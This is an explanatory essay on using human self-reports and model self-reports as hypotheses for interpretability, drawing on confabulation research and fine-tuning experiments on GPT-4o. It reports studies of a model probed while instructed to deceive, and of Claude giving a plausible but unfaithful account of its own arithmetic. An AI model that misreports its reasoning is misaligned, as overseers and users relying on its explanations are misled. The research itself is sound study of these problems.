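# How human explanations of their own reasoning can inform interpretability research

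## What people's explanations could offer interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network turns its input into its output. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one word or word fragment at a time. Training on examples adjusts billions of its internal numbers to improve its predictions, but nobody writes down the procedure it learns. Researchers have to guess at that procedure and test the guess, and people who can do the same task are an obvious source of guesses. For example, someone who has just added 36 and 59 may say "six and nine is fifteen, so I carried the one". A researcher may then ask whether a language model that answers 95 also computes a carry, and where in the network to look for it.

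### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model processes its input in layers. For each position in the text, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. Later layers use what earlier layers computed and add to it, and the final list determines the next word. If the model works out a carry on the way to 95, the carry has to be somewhere in these lists, but it isn't labeled and may not be in any single number. Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that a single number often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader.

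A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one variable off the activations. To look for a carry, a researcher would record activations from thousands of sums and label each sum by whether it carries. Training then finds a list of weights w and an offset b such that w · h + b is positive when the activation h comes from a carrying sum and negative otherwise. If the probe also succeeds on sums outside its training set, the activations contain information about the carry. However, a complicated probe may succeed by computing the carry itself from the digits. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes and a control task in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels. The gap between the two accuracies, called selectivity, roughly indicates how much of the probe's success is due to the activations.

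A probe can read a variable that the network does not use. The variable may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer drawing on it. Researchers test for use with interventions, in which they change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the parts of the activations they had identified with Texas, and switched on parts they had identified with California in a parallel sentence about Oakland, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

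The carry also allows an equally precise prediction. A researcher could run the network on 32 + 51, which needs no carry, and copy the part of the activation thought to represent the carry into the run on 36 + 59. If that part holds the carry and the network uses it, the answer should drop from 95 to 85. This kind of swap between two runs is called an interchange intervention.

Researchers can measure how much the information a probe reads from a model differs from the information the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They broke the model's activations into features, which are directions that each tend to correspond to one recognisable concept. They ranked these features once by their weight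 in the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller on statements not used in the rankings (about 12 percent against 8.5), so the probe-only features had some effect, though a weaker one. The experiment covers only one model and one task.

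A network can also depend on information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations belonging to the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A researcher who probed for a carry and found none could therefore still have missed something the network depends on. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' activations, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

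### Three things people can supply

Someone who says "I carried the one" offers a hypothesis about procedure, in which there is a variable, the carry, and the ones are added before the tens. Other people describe different procedures for the same kind of problem. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two judges sorted children's descriptions of their own subtractions. Some children said they remembered the answer, some counted down, some broke the problem into easier pieces from left to right, and some subtracted the units and then the tens. Participants in *Give or Take* reported recalling the answer for 63 percent of additions, counting for 24 percent and transforming the problem for 10 percent. This variety is useful for interpretability because each procedure predicts something different. A network that only recalls stored answers doesn't need a carry, and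 one that works from left to right should have an estimate of the tens before it has the last digit.

People's vocabulary of concepts can also be useful, even when they cannot describe a procedure. Doctors, for example, have the concept of preeclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. Lindsey and colleagues described a patient with symptoms of preeclampsia to Claude 3.5 Haiku, without naming the disorder, and asked which other symptom to check for. They found features for preeclampsia active inside the model. When they suppressed these features, the model suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of a rival diagnosis, instead of visual disturbances. Without the doctors' concept, the researchers would have had no name for these features. Probing depends even more on human vocabulary because, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out, a probe can only look for properties that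 someone chose beforehand. Networks may also use units of information that people have no word for. Barez and colleagues count these as concepts too, and note that researchers have explored them far less than familiar ones.

The third contribution is a set of requirements on the form of an explanation, such as not introducing too many new terms. These requirements don't describe how the network works, but they are part of how interpretability is usually understood. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) defines it as the ability to give explanations in terms a human can understand, ideally as if-then rules. Experiments can make such requirements more exact. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people use explanations to predict a system's response, check a suggested response, and judge whether a changed input would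 alter its correctness. Newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated variables did. Researchers can also borrow a whole form of explanation. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) treats a neuron as a reason and computes how strongly it counts in favour of a proposition, such as that an image shows the digit 2.

Requiring explanations to take a certain form can do harm if researchers mistake that form for evidence that an explanation is true. Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* distinguishes feeling that one understands from having a true explanation, and warns that a bias towards intelligible accounts may lead researchers away from the truth. The true explanation of a network may be complicated.

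### The argument for using them, and its weak points

The argument has three premises: people's reports partly track how they do a task, a network that learned from human data may do the task in a similar way, and tests on the network's internals can show whether it does. Each premise has some support but is open to an obvious doubt.

Brain recordings partly support what people report about how they do arithmetic. *Oscillatory EEG Correlates of Arithmetic Strategies* describes an experiment by Grabner and De Smedt in which participants solved additions and subtractions and indicated after each one whether they had recalled the answer or worked it out. Electrical activity at the scalp differed between the two kinds of report, even when the researchers compared only large problems. *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a review of eye-tracking studies, likewise concludes that where people look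 reflects the procedures they use. This evidence is fairly coarse, because the recordings distinguish recall from calculation but do not establish that a person who reports carrying a digit did so.

People's accounts of their own reasoning are also often unreliable, and accuracy is only one of their purposes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) links human explanations to stories that people compose afterwards to justify their actions, and lists teaching, blame and persuasion among the uses of explanation. For example, someone who describes the schoolbook method of addition may be explaining how people should add rather than how they did it themselves.

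Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they often reproduce how people behave. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 156 published studies, in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people, which makes the 81 percent much weaker evidence that models behave like people.

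Even if a language model's outputs matched people's perfectly, it could produce them differently, since training rewards the right next word however the network arrives at it. Models also seem to learn words differently. Barez and colleagues report that language models acquire words mainly in order of frequency, whereas for children it also matters how concrete and how long a word is. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which reports circular representations of numbers in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, suggests that the model probably doesn't find the month six months after August the way people do, such as by reciting the names.

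The swap from Texas to California is an example of a successful test on internals. Besides the intervention, such a test requires a causal model and a map. The researcher first writes the human explanation as a causal model, a set of variables and rules that predict what happens when a variable changes, and then maps each variable to some part of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. The researcher would find a carry even in a network that never carries, because the map itself would compute it. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which are weighted sums like the probe above. This assumes that the network stores the variable in linear form, which Barez and colleagues judge to be true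 in some settings and false in others.

Negative results are also hard to interpret. A network may hold the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes nothing. The tools are limited too. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

With these doubts in view, the premises become three questions to ask wherever someone sets a human explanation beside a network:

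1. Is the report true of the person?
2. Does the network work the same way?
3. Could the test that the researchers used have told either way?

The questions also fit concepts and requirements on form, with a little adjustment. A concept is true of the person if people rely on it while doing the task, and not only when they talk about the task afterwards. A requirement on form is true of the person if explanations that meet it help. The answers to the questions can differ. For example, someone who says "I carried the one" but in fact remembered the answer has given a false report. A network might still compute a carry, in which case the report would have been a good hypothesis about the network. If a test would give the same result whether or not a hypothesis is true of the network, it leaves the question about the network unanswered, however striking the result.

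### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a network's output can be good in two separate senses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls it plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when asked how, wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their tracing suggested that the model had instead used two paths, one that estimated the sum's rough size ("near 92") and another that determined its last digit, 5. The model's explanation is plausible and arithmetically correct, but it is not faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that even a correct argument for an answer is unfaithful if the model reached the answer by other means. If the tracing is right, a faithful explanation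 would be that the model combined "somewhere near 92" with "ends in 5", which many people would find a strange way to get to 95.

Language models' explanations tend to be more plausible than faithful, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), because training on human text rewards answers that resemble human ones. This is most dangerous when someone acts on the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the model's reasoning. The judge cannot tell that the account is false from how convincing it is. Researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process either, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions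 and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

The same two terms apply to people. A person can explain a choice sincerely and convincingly but be wrong about what led to it. Psychologists call this confabulation.

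## How accurately people report their own decisions

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a well-known experiment on confabulation. Interviewers in a shop, presenting the task as a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everybody said no. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments.

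People also name causes that had no effect. In another experiment by the same researchers, students watched a short documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 percent of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a judgement by considering what would plausibly cause a judgement of that kind, rather than by remembering how they made it. A stocking's knit or sheerness is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table. Many of people's beliefs about causes come from their culture, and these beliefs are often right. Someone who says "I stopped because the light changed" is applying a rule everyone knows, which usually gives the correct cause. People go wrong when the real cause is implausible, or when a plausible cause happened to make no difference.

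If people explain their judgements from shared beliefs about what causes them, an outsider with the same beliefs should be able to name the causes just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then reported how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Outsiders who had not read the file guessed the same influences from one-line descriptions of the facts.

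For intelligence, the participants' average reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects of the five facts, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) For the other three judgements, the participants' reports correlated between −0.31 and 0.14 with the actual effects, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows introspection only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation.

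### What differences between groups can show

These experiments measure effects by comparing groups of people, but each report comes from one person. Nisbett and Wilson's word-association experiment shows most clearly why this matters. In it, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean–moon", and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. On average, memorising a related word pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10 to 20 percent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

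However, of every 20 students who gave the expected answer after seeing the related word pair, about 10 would probably have given it anyway. For those students, "my mother uses Tide" may be the correct and complete explanation. Neither the students nor the experimenters can tell which students these are, because nobody observed what each student would have said without seeing the pair.

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, object that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that denies people access to it. On this definition, an effect is the difference between two versions of an experiment that different people went through. Each participant goes through only one version, so they cannot find this difference by examining their own thoughts. Smith and Miller also argue that Nisbett and Wilson never define the processes that people supposedly cannot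 report, and that no result could refute their position. They reanalysed the data from the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes.

Averaging may have hidden some of this access, because Nisbett and Bellows compared average reports with average effects. Suppose the spilled coffee made half of the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and everyone reported this correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be near zero, so the analysis would miss each participant's accuracy. Each correlation was also computed from only five facts.

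The objection weakens the word-association result but doesn't overturn it. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. For each pair, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number influenced, which they estimated from the difference between the groups. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244 percent across the eight expected answers. For some answers nobody reported a real influence, while for others far more students reported an influence than the estimated number influenced. The estimates are rough, but uncertainty about individual students cannot explain a mismatch this large.

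Another problem with the stocking experiment is that position was correlated with people's choices but may not have caused them, as Newell and Shanks (2014) point out in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. People may have examined the stockings one by one from left to right, and Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that shoppers have a habit of holding off on the first things they see. In that case, the order of inspection caused the choices, and someone who denied that position mattered was at least partly right.

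A shopper may even have felt that the last pair was smoother and chosen it for that reason. The stockings were identical, so the shopper's belief about them would be false, but the report of the decision would be true. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical study of the stocking case, makes a related argument that sceptics have expected people to introspect the causes of a mental process, when they should expect them to introspect only the process itself. But if a person can report "it felt smoother" and not what made it feel smoother, the report leaves out the one factor that would have let someone predict the choice.

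Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several of these weaknesses. They chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish.

### Choice blindness

An experiment can avoid the problem of groups by catching a single person giving reasons for a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues did this in 2005, in a study of what psychologists now call choice blindness. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes the procedure, in which participants see two faces and choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then shows them the face they chose and asks them to justify the choice. On some trials, the experimenter secretly shows them the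 other face instead. Participants who miss the switch explain why this face is the more attractive of the two. Later experiments found the same effect with economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements.

This experiment can show that one person's explanation is wrong without comparing groups. The participant explains why they chose a face they had rejected a moment earlier, so the reasons they give cannot be the reasons for their actual choice. A fluent, sincere explanation is therefore weak evidence that the speaker has access to the reasons for their decision.

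It is less clear what people do on ordinary trials. They might remember their real reasons when they are given the face they chose, and invent reasons only when they are given the other one. *People confabulate with high confidence* discusses choice blindness alongside other experiments in which people had reasonable access to what drove their decisions. According to its full title, people confabulate when only "weak internal variables" support their decisions, which would presumably include a choice between two faces they like about equally.

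### Attended steps and inferred reasons

Ericsson and Simon's (1980) model, in *Verbal Reports as Data*, helps predict which reports will be accurate. In this model, people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory, which holds what they have in mind at the moment. Someone adding 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method has to keep the carried 1 in mind while adding the tens, so they can report carrying it. Shoppers asked why they preferred a pair of stockings have to say what caused their judgement. The relation between the cause and the judgement may never have been in their short-term memory, in which case they have to infer it. Researchers who collect think-aloud protocols therefore ask people to say what they are thinking, and avoid asking them to explain it.

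An older experiment by Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, fits this account. Participants had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When participants were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third reported that this hint had helped them. Some participants had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord beforehand, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any role. Participants could report the idea of a swinging cord because they had it in mind, but they had to guess where it came from.

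Attention seems to matter for simpler reports too. In *Limits on Introspection*, participants estimated their response time after each trial of a task. Their estimates closely followed their actual response times when they had only one task to do. Doing a second task at the same time slowed their responses, but their estimates didn't include this delay.

Nisbett and Wilson would accept much of this. They grant that people know what they were attending to, what they felt and what they intended, and they call this access to content, as opposed to process. In their example, an acquaintance said he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's last name, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson reply that this leaves the process unexplained, since he could not say how the uncle's name had come to him.

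That is a fair complaint for a psychologist who wants to know how memory retrieves a name, but it matters less for interpretability. A report such as "First my uncle's name, then my mother's" or "I carried the one" suggests an intermediate variable for a causal model and its place in the order of steps, and a researcher can look for both in a network. Neither report describes how neurons or activations carry out a step, but the researcher only needs the steps to write down the causal model.

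### Comparing reported weights with fitted ones

Nisbett and Wilson knew of a few studies that fitted their view poorly, in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could state, with at least some accuracy, how much weight they gave to different pieces of information. Nisbett and Wilson suspected these professionals were repeating rules from their training, and asked for controls that would separate such knowledge from introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues used such a control with members of the general public in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Researchers have since adapted their task for language models.

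Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice so that they could not rush through. They knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices".

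After exclusions, the five studies included 1,144 people. Participants chose between homes in two studies, one with the same pairs for everyone (237 people) and one with new pairs for each participant (251). In a third study (235), participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. In the last two studies, observers (212 and 209) reported on the choices of people from the first home study and the film study.

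To judge a report, the researchers needed to know how the person had actually chosen, and they estimated this from the choices alone. Their basic model gives each attribute a weight w between −1 and 1 and scales each attribute's values x to lie between 0 and 1. The value V of an option is the sum of its weighted attributes, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉. People don't always choose the option with the higher value, so the model turns the difference in value into a probability:

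P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

Here β measures how consistently the person's choices follow the values. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is high, even a small difference in value decides it. Equivalently, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals β(V_A − V_B), which makes it easy to infer the weights from the choices.

In a simplified case, the homes differ only in size and kitchen quality. In 20 pairs, home A is larger by 0.5 on the scale and the kitchens are equally good. The participant chooses A 18 times, so the odds are 18 to 2, or 9. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, and this must equal β × w_size × 0.5, so β × w_size is about 4.4. In another 20 pairs, the homes are equally large and A's kitchen is better by 0.5. The participant chooses A 12 times, so the odds are 12 to 8, or 1.5, and the same calculation gives β × w_kitchen ≈ 0.8. Size therefore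 counted a little more than five times as much as the kitchen. If the participant reports having cared far more about size, the report is about right.

Researchers can check the estimate against choices that involve a trade-off. When A is larger by 0.5 but its kitchen is worse by 0.5, the odds of choosing A should be 9 / 1.5 = 6, so the participant should choose it about 86 percent of the time.

The example also shows why the experiment had to be long. Someone who ignored kitchens would choose A in about 10 of the second 20 pairs, and chance would give 12 or more about a quarter of the time. These 20 choices are too few to distinguish a small weight on the kitchen from none. Morris and colleagues simulated participants with known weights and found that they needed about as many choices as they used. In the real experiment, the options also differed on many attributes at once, so a program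 searched for the nine weights and the β that best fit all of a person's choices.

Many people simplify such choices. Morris and colleagues allowed for this with three shortcuts:

- deciding on a single attribute and ignoring the rest
- giving every attribute that matters the same weight
- noting only which option is better on an attribute, without considering by how much

These shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible methods, including the basic model. The program fitted all six to each person, with a penalty for more flexible methods, then averaged the weights, counting more probable methods more heavily. Only 40 percent of people used the basic model. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they may have compared accurate reports with the wrong weights.

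For each person, Morris and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. The table shows the average correlations and the share of people who described their whole method correctly.

| Study | Mean correlation | Without people who used one attribute | Top three attributes only | Whole method correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 35% |
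| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 47% |

Someone who chose by size alone gets a perfect correlation just by naming size, so the third column leaves out people who chose by a single attribute. They made up about half of the people in the home studies and 15 percent in the film study, and leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly. People might also score well by knowing which attributes they had ignored, without knowing much about those they had used. The fourth column, which keeps only the three attributes each person weighted most heavily, suggests that this was not the main reason for their accuracy with homes. With films, people were clearly less accurate about the attributes that mattered most to them.

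People were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes than about how much each one had counted. Those who used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who did not. Between 35 and 47 percent got all three shortcuts right, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Part of the gap in accuracy may come from the fitting program, which recovered the weights almost perfectly in simulations but identified the right shortcuts for only about 80 to 90 percent of the artificial participants.

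#### The observer control

People could report their decisions accurately by guessing well. They might have noticed that they kept choosing the larger home, or assumed that they care about size because most people do. Morris and colleagues therefore matched each observer with an earlier participant. The observer saw the same 100 pairs, learned each time which option the participant had taken, and had to press the same button. The observer then answered the same questions about how the participant had chosen. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy, but the original participants had not.

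For homes, the participants' correlations were on average 0.17 higher than the observers', which were about 0.63. For films, the difference was 0.25, and the observers reached only about 0.32. Participants were also 24 to 35 percent more likely than observers to identify the correct method. The participants therefore passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set. Their test was also harder, because these observers had seen every choice, while Nisbett and Wilson's had only short descriptions. But the observers' correlation of about 0.63 for homes also shows that a person could produce much of an accurate report by inference alone.

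The remaining advantage may come from introspection or from other private knowledge. Someone may know from past experience that they hate small homes and report that, without any access to how they chose this time. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such knowledge. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled their participant demographically, and so might share the same assumptions, were no better at reading the participant's choices. The researchers do not consider this conclusive and suggest a better experiment, which would shift a person's weights in a way the person could not have predicted and check whether their report shifts too.

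#### How far the result extends

Decision scientists had expected people to be less accurate. Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 researchers in the field, who were not among the 1,144, and asked them to predict the results. They predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and senior faculty predicted 0.32. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. Their prediction about methods, 36 percent, was almost exactly right.

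Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect in some people to worse than chance in others, and Morris and colleagues could not explain why. Neither reasoning ability nor people's ratings of their own self-insight predicted accuracy, so researchers cannot identify accurate reporters by asking them how well they know their own minds.

The task may have made introspection easier than it usually is. A table named every attribute, and participants knew to watch how they were choosing. They also made the same kind of low-stakes decision a hundred times, which may have pushed them towards simple strategies that are easy to describe. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that attributes may be harder to report when the options don't spell them out. In modelling the choices, they assumed that each person's weights stayed the same throughout and that attributes did not interact. They argue that wrong assumptions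 would mostly add noise, so that people's real accuracy is probably higher than measured.

People's reports were much less accurate in a smaller experiment on food. For the undergraduate thesis *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) had 471 people each make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9 percent gave the top rank to the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, close to the 11 percent expected from guessing. People may know less about how they choose food. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much each of nine attributes mattered, and Farber could not assign 53.8 percent of the participants to any systematic strategy. If the estimates were mostly noise, even perfect reports would fail to match them.

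### Which reports to test on a network

The best candidates are reports that people give while working, or immediately afterwards, of the steps and intermediate results they had in mind. Those steps and results translate directly into the variables of a causal model, and Ericsson and Simon's account gives a reason to expect the reports to be accurate.

Reported weights are also worth testing, at least when people chose repeatedly between options with clearly stated attributes. The weights are numerical, so if people report caring five times as much about size as about kitchens, a researcher can check whether a network trades the two off at the same rate, and then whether intervening on its representation of size shifts its choices by the predicted amount. The film results and the variation between people are reasons to fit weights to each person's choices too, rather than rely on the report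 alone.

People's reports of how they combined the attributes are less reliable. Most people got some part of this wrong, so it is safer to test several possible rules against each other, including the reported one.

The weakest self-reports are the reasons people give afterwards for a single choice. Choice blindness shows that people can give reasons for choices they never made, and their reasons are least reliable about factors such as order, position and the presence of other people. These reasons are still useful evidence of what people find plausible, but they are a poor starting point for learning how someone made a decision. The fact that nobody mentioned a variable is also not a good reason to leave it out of a causal model. A model built from the shoppers' explanations would have left out the position of the stockings and the order in which people looked at them.

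People's reports of their own judgements can be useful to interpretability research even if they do not come from introspection. In the job-applicant experiment, people correctly reported what had shaped their judgements of intelligence, but outsiders with no access to those judgements were also right, so the accuracy of the reports is not evidence of introspection. An accurate report is still enough to form a hypothesis about how a network might make the same judgement.

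## Asking language models to report how they decide

Researchers can also ask a language model that has chosen between two homes to explain its choice. An accurate explanation would give them a hypothesis about its internals with little effort. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 suggests that a model's explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which Adam Morris also worked on, adapted the method he and his colleagues had used on people. It compared the weights that models reported with weights fitted to their choices.

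### Training random preferences into a model

Researchers can set a model's preferences, which they can't do with a person. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models released in 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, meaning they continued the models' training on examples chosen for a purpose.

The examples were choices by 100 imaginary agents. Each agent chose between two options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth or refrigerators for Thor, and the options varied on the same five attributes each time. For each agent, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the agent took the option with the higher weighted sum. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −60 for floor area and 30 for ceiling height. Condo A scores 0.5 higher than condo B on both attributes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the condos are otherwise equal. The difference between A's sum and B's is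 −60 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.5 = −15, so Macbeth takes B, the smaller condo with the lower ceilings. Because the weights were random, knowing what people usually like would not help anyone guess this choice.

Each model was trained on 5,000 choices, 50 per agent, without being shown the weights. It then made 50 new choices for each agent. The researchers used regression, a fitting method similar to the one Morris and colleagues had used for people, to estimate the weights behind these new choices. The estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

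To get reports, the researchers showed the model two more options and asked how heavily it was weighing each attribute, from −100 to 100, without giving its decision. They asked ten times per agent and averaged the answers. Every choice and every report had a separate context, so the model could not see its earlier choices and work out its weights from them, as people might have done.

The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense might have contributed, because the fine-tuning was imperfect. If GPT-4o had kept some of its old preference for large condos, a common-sense guess about its preferences would have been partly right. The researchers therefore asked the original models the same questions. Those models' answers correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' weights, so common sense explains very little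 of the accuracy.

### Training models to report more accurately

The researchers then fine-tuned the models a second time, on examples of the question about weights paired with the right answer. They trained the models on 50 of the agents, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the two halves. They used the random weights as the right answers, not the slightly different weights the models had learned, because the differences probably came from common sense and they did not want to train the models to report common sense.

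They then tested whether this training also helped the models report preferences that the researchers had not instilled. The models made choices for 100 new agents (for example, which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer) and reported their weights for these choices. The table gives the correlations between reported and estimated weights.

| Weights and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
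| Random weights, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80, and conclude that trained models are about as accurate. However, the human and model figures were calculated differently. Morris and colleagues computed a correlation over nine attributes for each person, then averaged the results. Plunkett and colleagues pooled the five attributes of all 100 agents into one correlation over 500 points.

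Pooling the agents can greatly lower the correlation. Suppose a model's actual weights are 20, 40 and 60 for both Macbeth and Thor, and it reports 1, 2 and 3 for Macbeth but 70, 80 and 90 for Thor. The correlation is 1 for each agent separately, but only about 0.11 when the six points are pooled, because the reports for Thor are so much higher than those for Macbeth. Pooling can also raise the correlation. If a model's reports reflected only that Macbeth's weights were mostly positive and Thor's mostly negative, the pooled correlation would be positive even though the reports did not show which attributes mattered most to either agent. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether people or models report their weights more accurately.

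The native weights were not random, so common sense may have shaped both the choices and the reports, and a correlation of 0.46 could arise without the model having any special access to its own choices. Common sense is a less likely explanation for the improvement after training, because examples about Macbeth's random preferences don't teach a model anything about choosing cereal. But they might teach it to use the scale more consistently, which would raise a pooled correlation. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only reports of weights, so it is unclear whether the training would help models describe anything else.

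### Could the models be recalling facts about themselves?

The models could not have guessed their weights from common sense, because the weights were random, or from their earlier choices, because those were in separate contexts. But this does not establish how they produced their reports. Training may have taught GPT-4o to choose small condos for Macbeth and, as a side effect, to state that Macbeth dislikes large ones. The model could then retrieve this statement when asked. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility and do not claim that the models introspected. The stored fact might also be about Macbeth rather than the model, since GPT-4o was prompted to imagine being Macbeth.

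Morris and colleagues suggested an experiment to rule out such stored knowledge in people, and it should be easier to run on a model. A researcher could intervene to make ceiling height count for less in Macbeth's choices, then, with the intervention still in place, ask the model how much each attribute counts. If the choices changed but the report did not, the report would probably come from a stored fact. Researchers could still draw a hypothesis from it, as they can from people's reports.

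### Privileged access and second-order computation

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets out two conditions that an experiment must meet to establish introspection. The first, privileged access, requires the report to depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's requirement that a report be more accurate than an observer's guess.

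Their second condition, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation of another representation. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses activations that represent the reviewer's opinion, but this would not count as introspection. A second-order representation would have content such as "I am treating this review as positive" or "I guessed that answer".

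An accurate report with privileged access can still fail the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large. If alterations tend to make activations larger, the rule would often be right, and it would depend on something internal. But because it detects only size, it would miss an alteration that left the size unchanged and wrongly report one when an activation was large for some other reason. Researchers who rely on such reports may therefore find them accurate in one experiment and wrong in the next.

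This is a demanding definition of introspection. Some philosophers think that people know their own minds through the same inferences they use to understand others, and Singh and colleagues grant that a model could more easily meet a definition based on this view. They have no direct test for second-order computation, but they suggest looking for experiments in which first-order and second-order explanations predict different reports, and for evidence of a separate mechanism inside the network.

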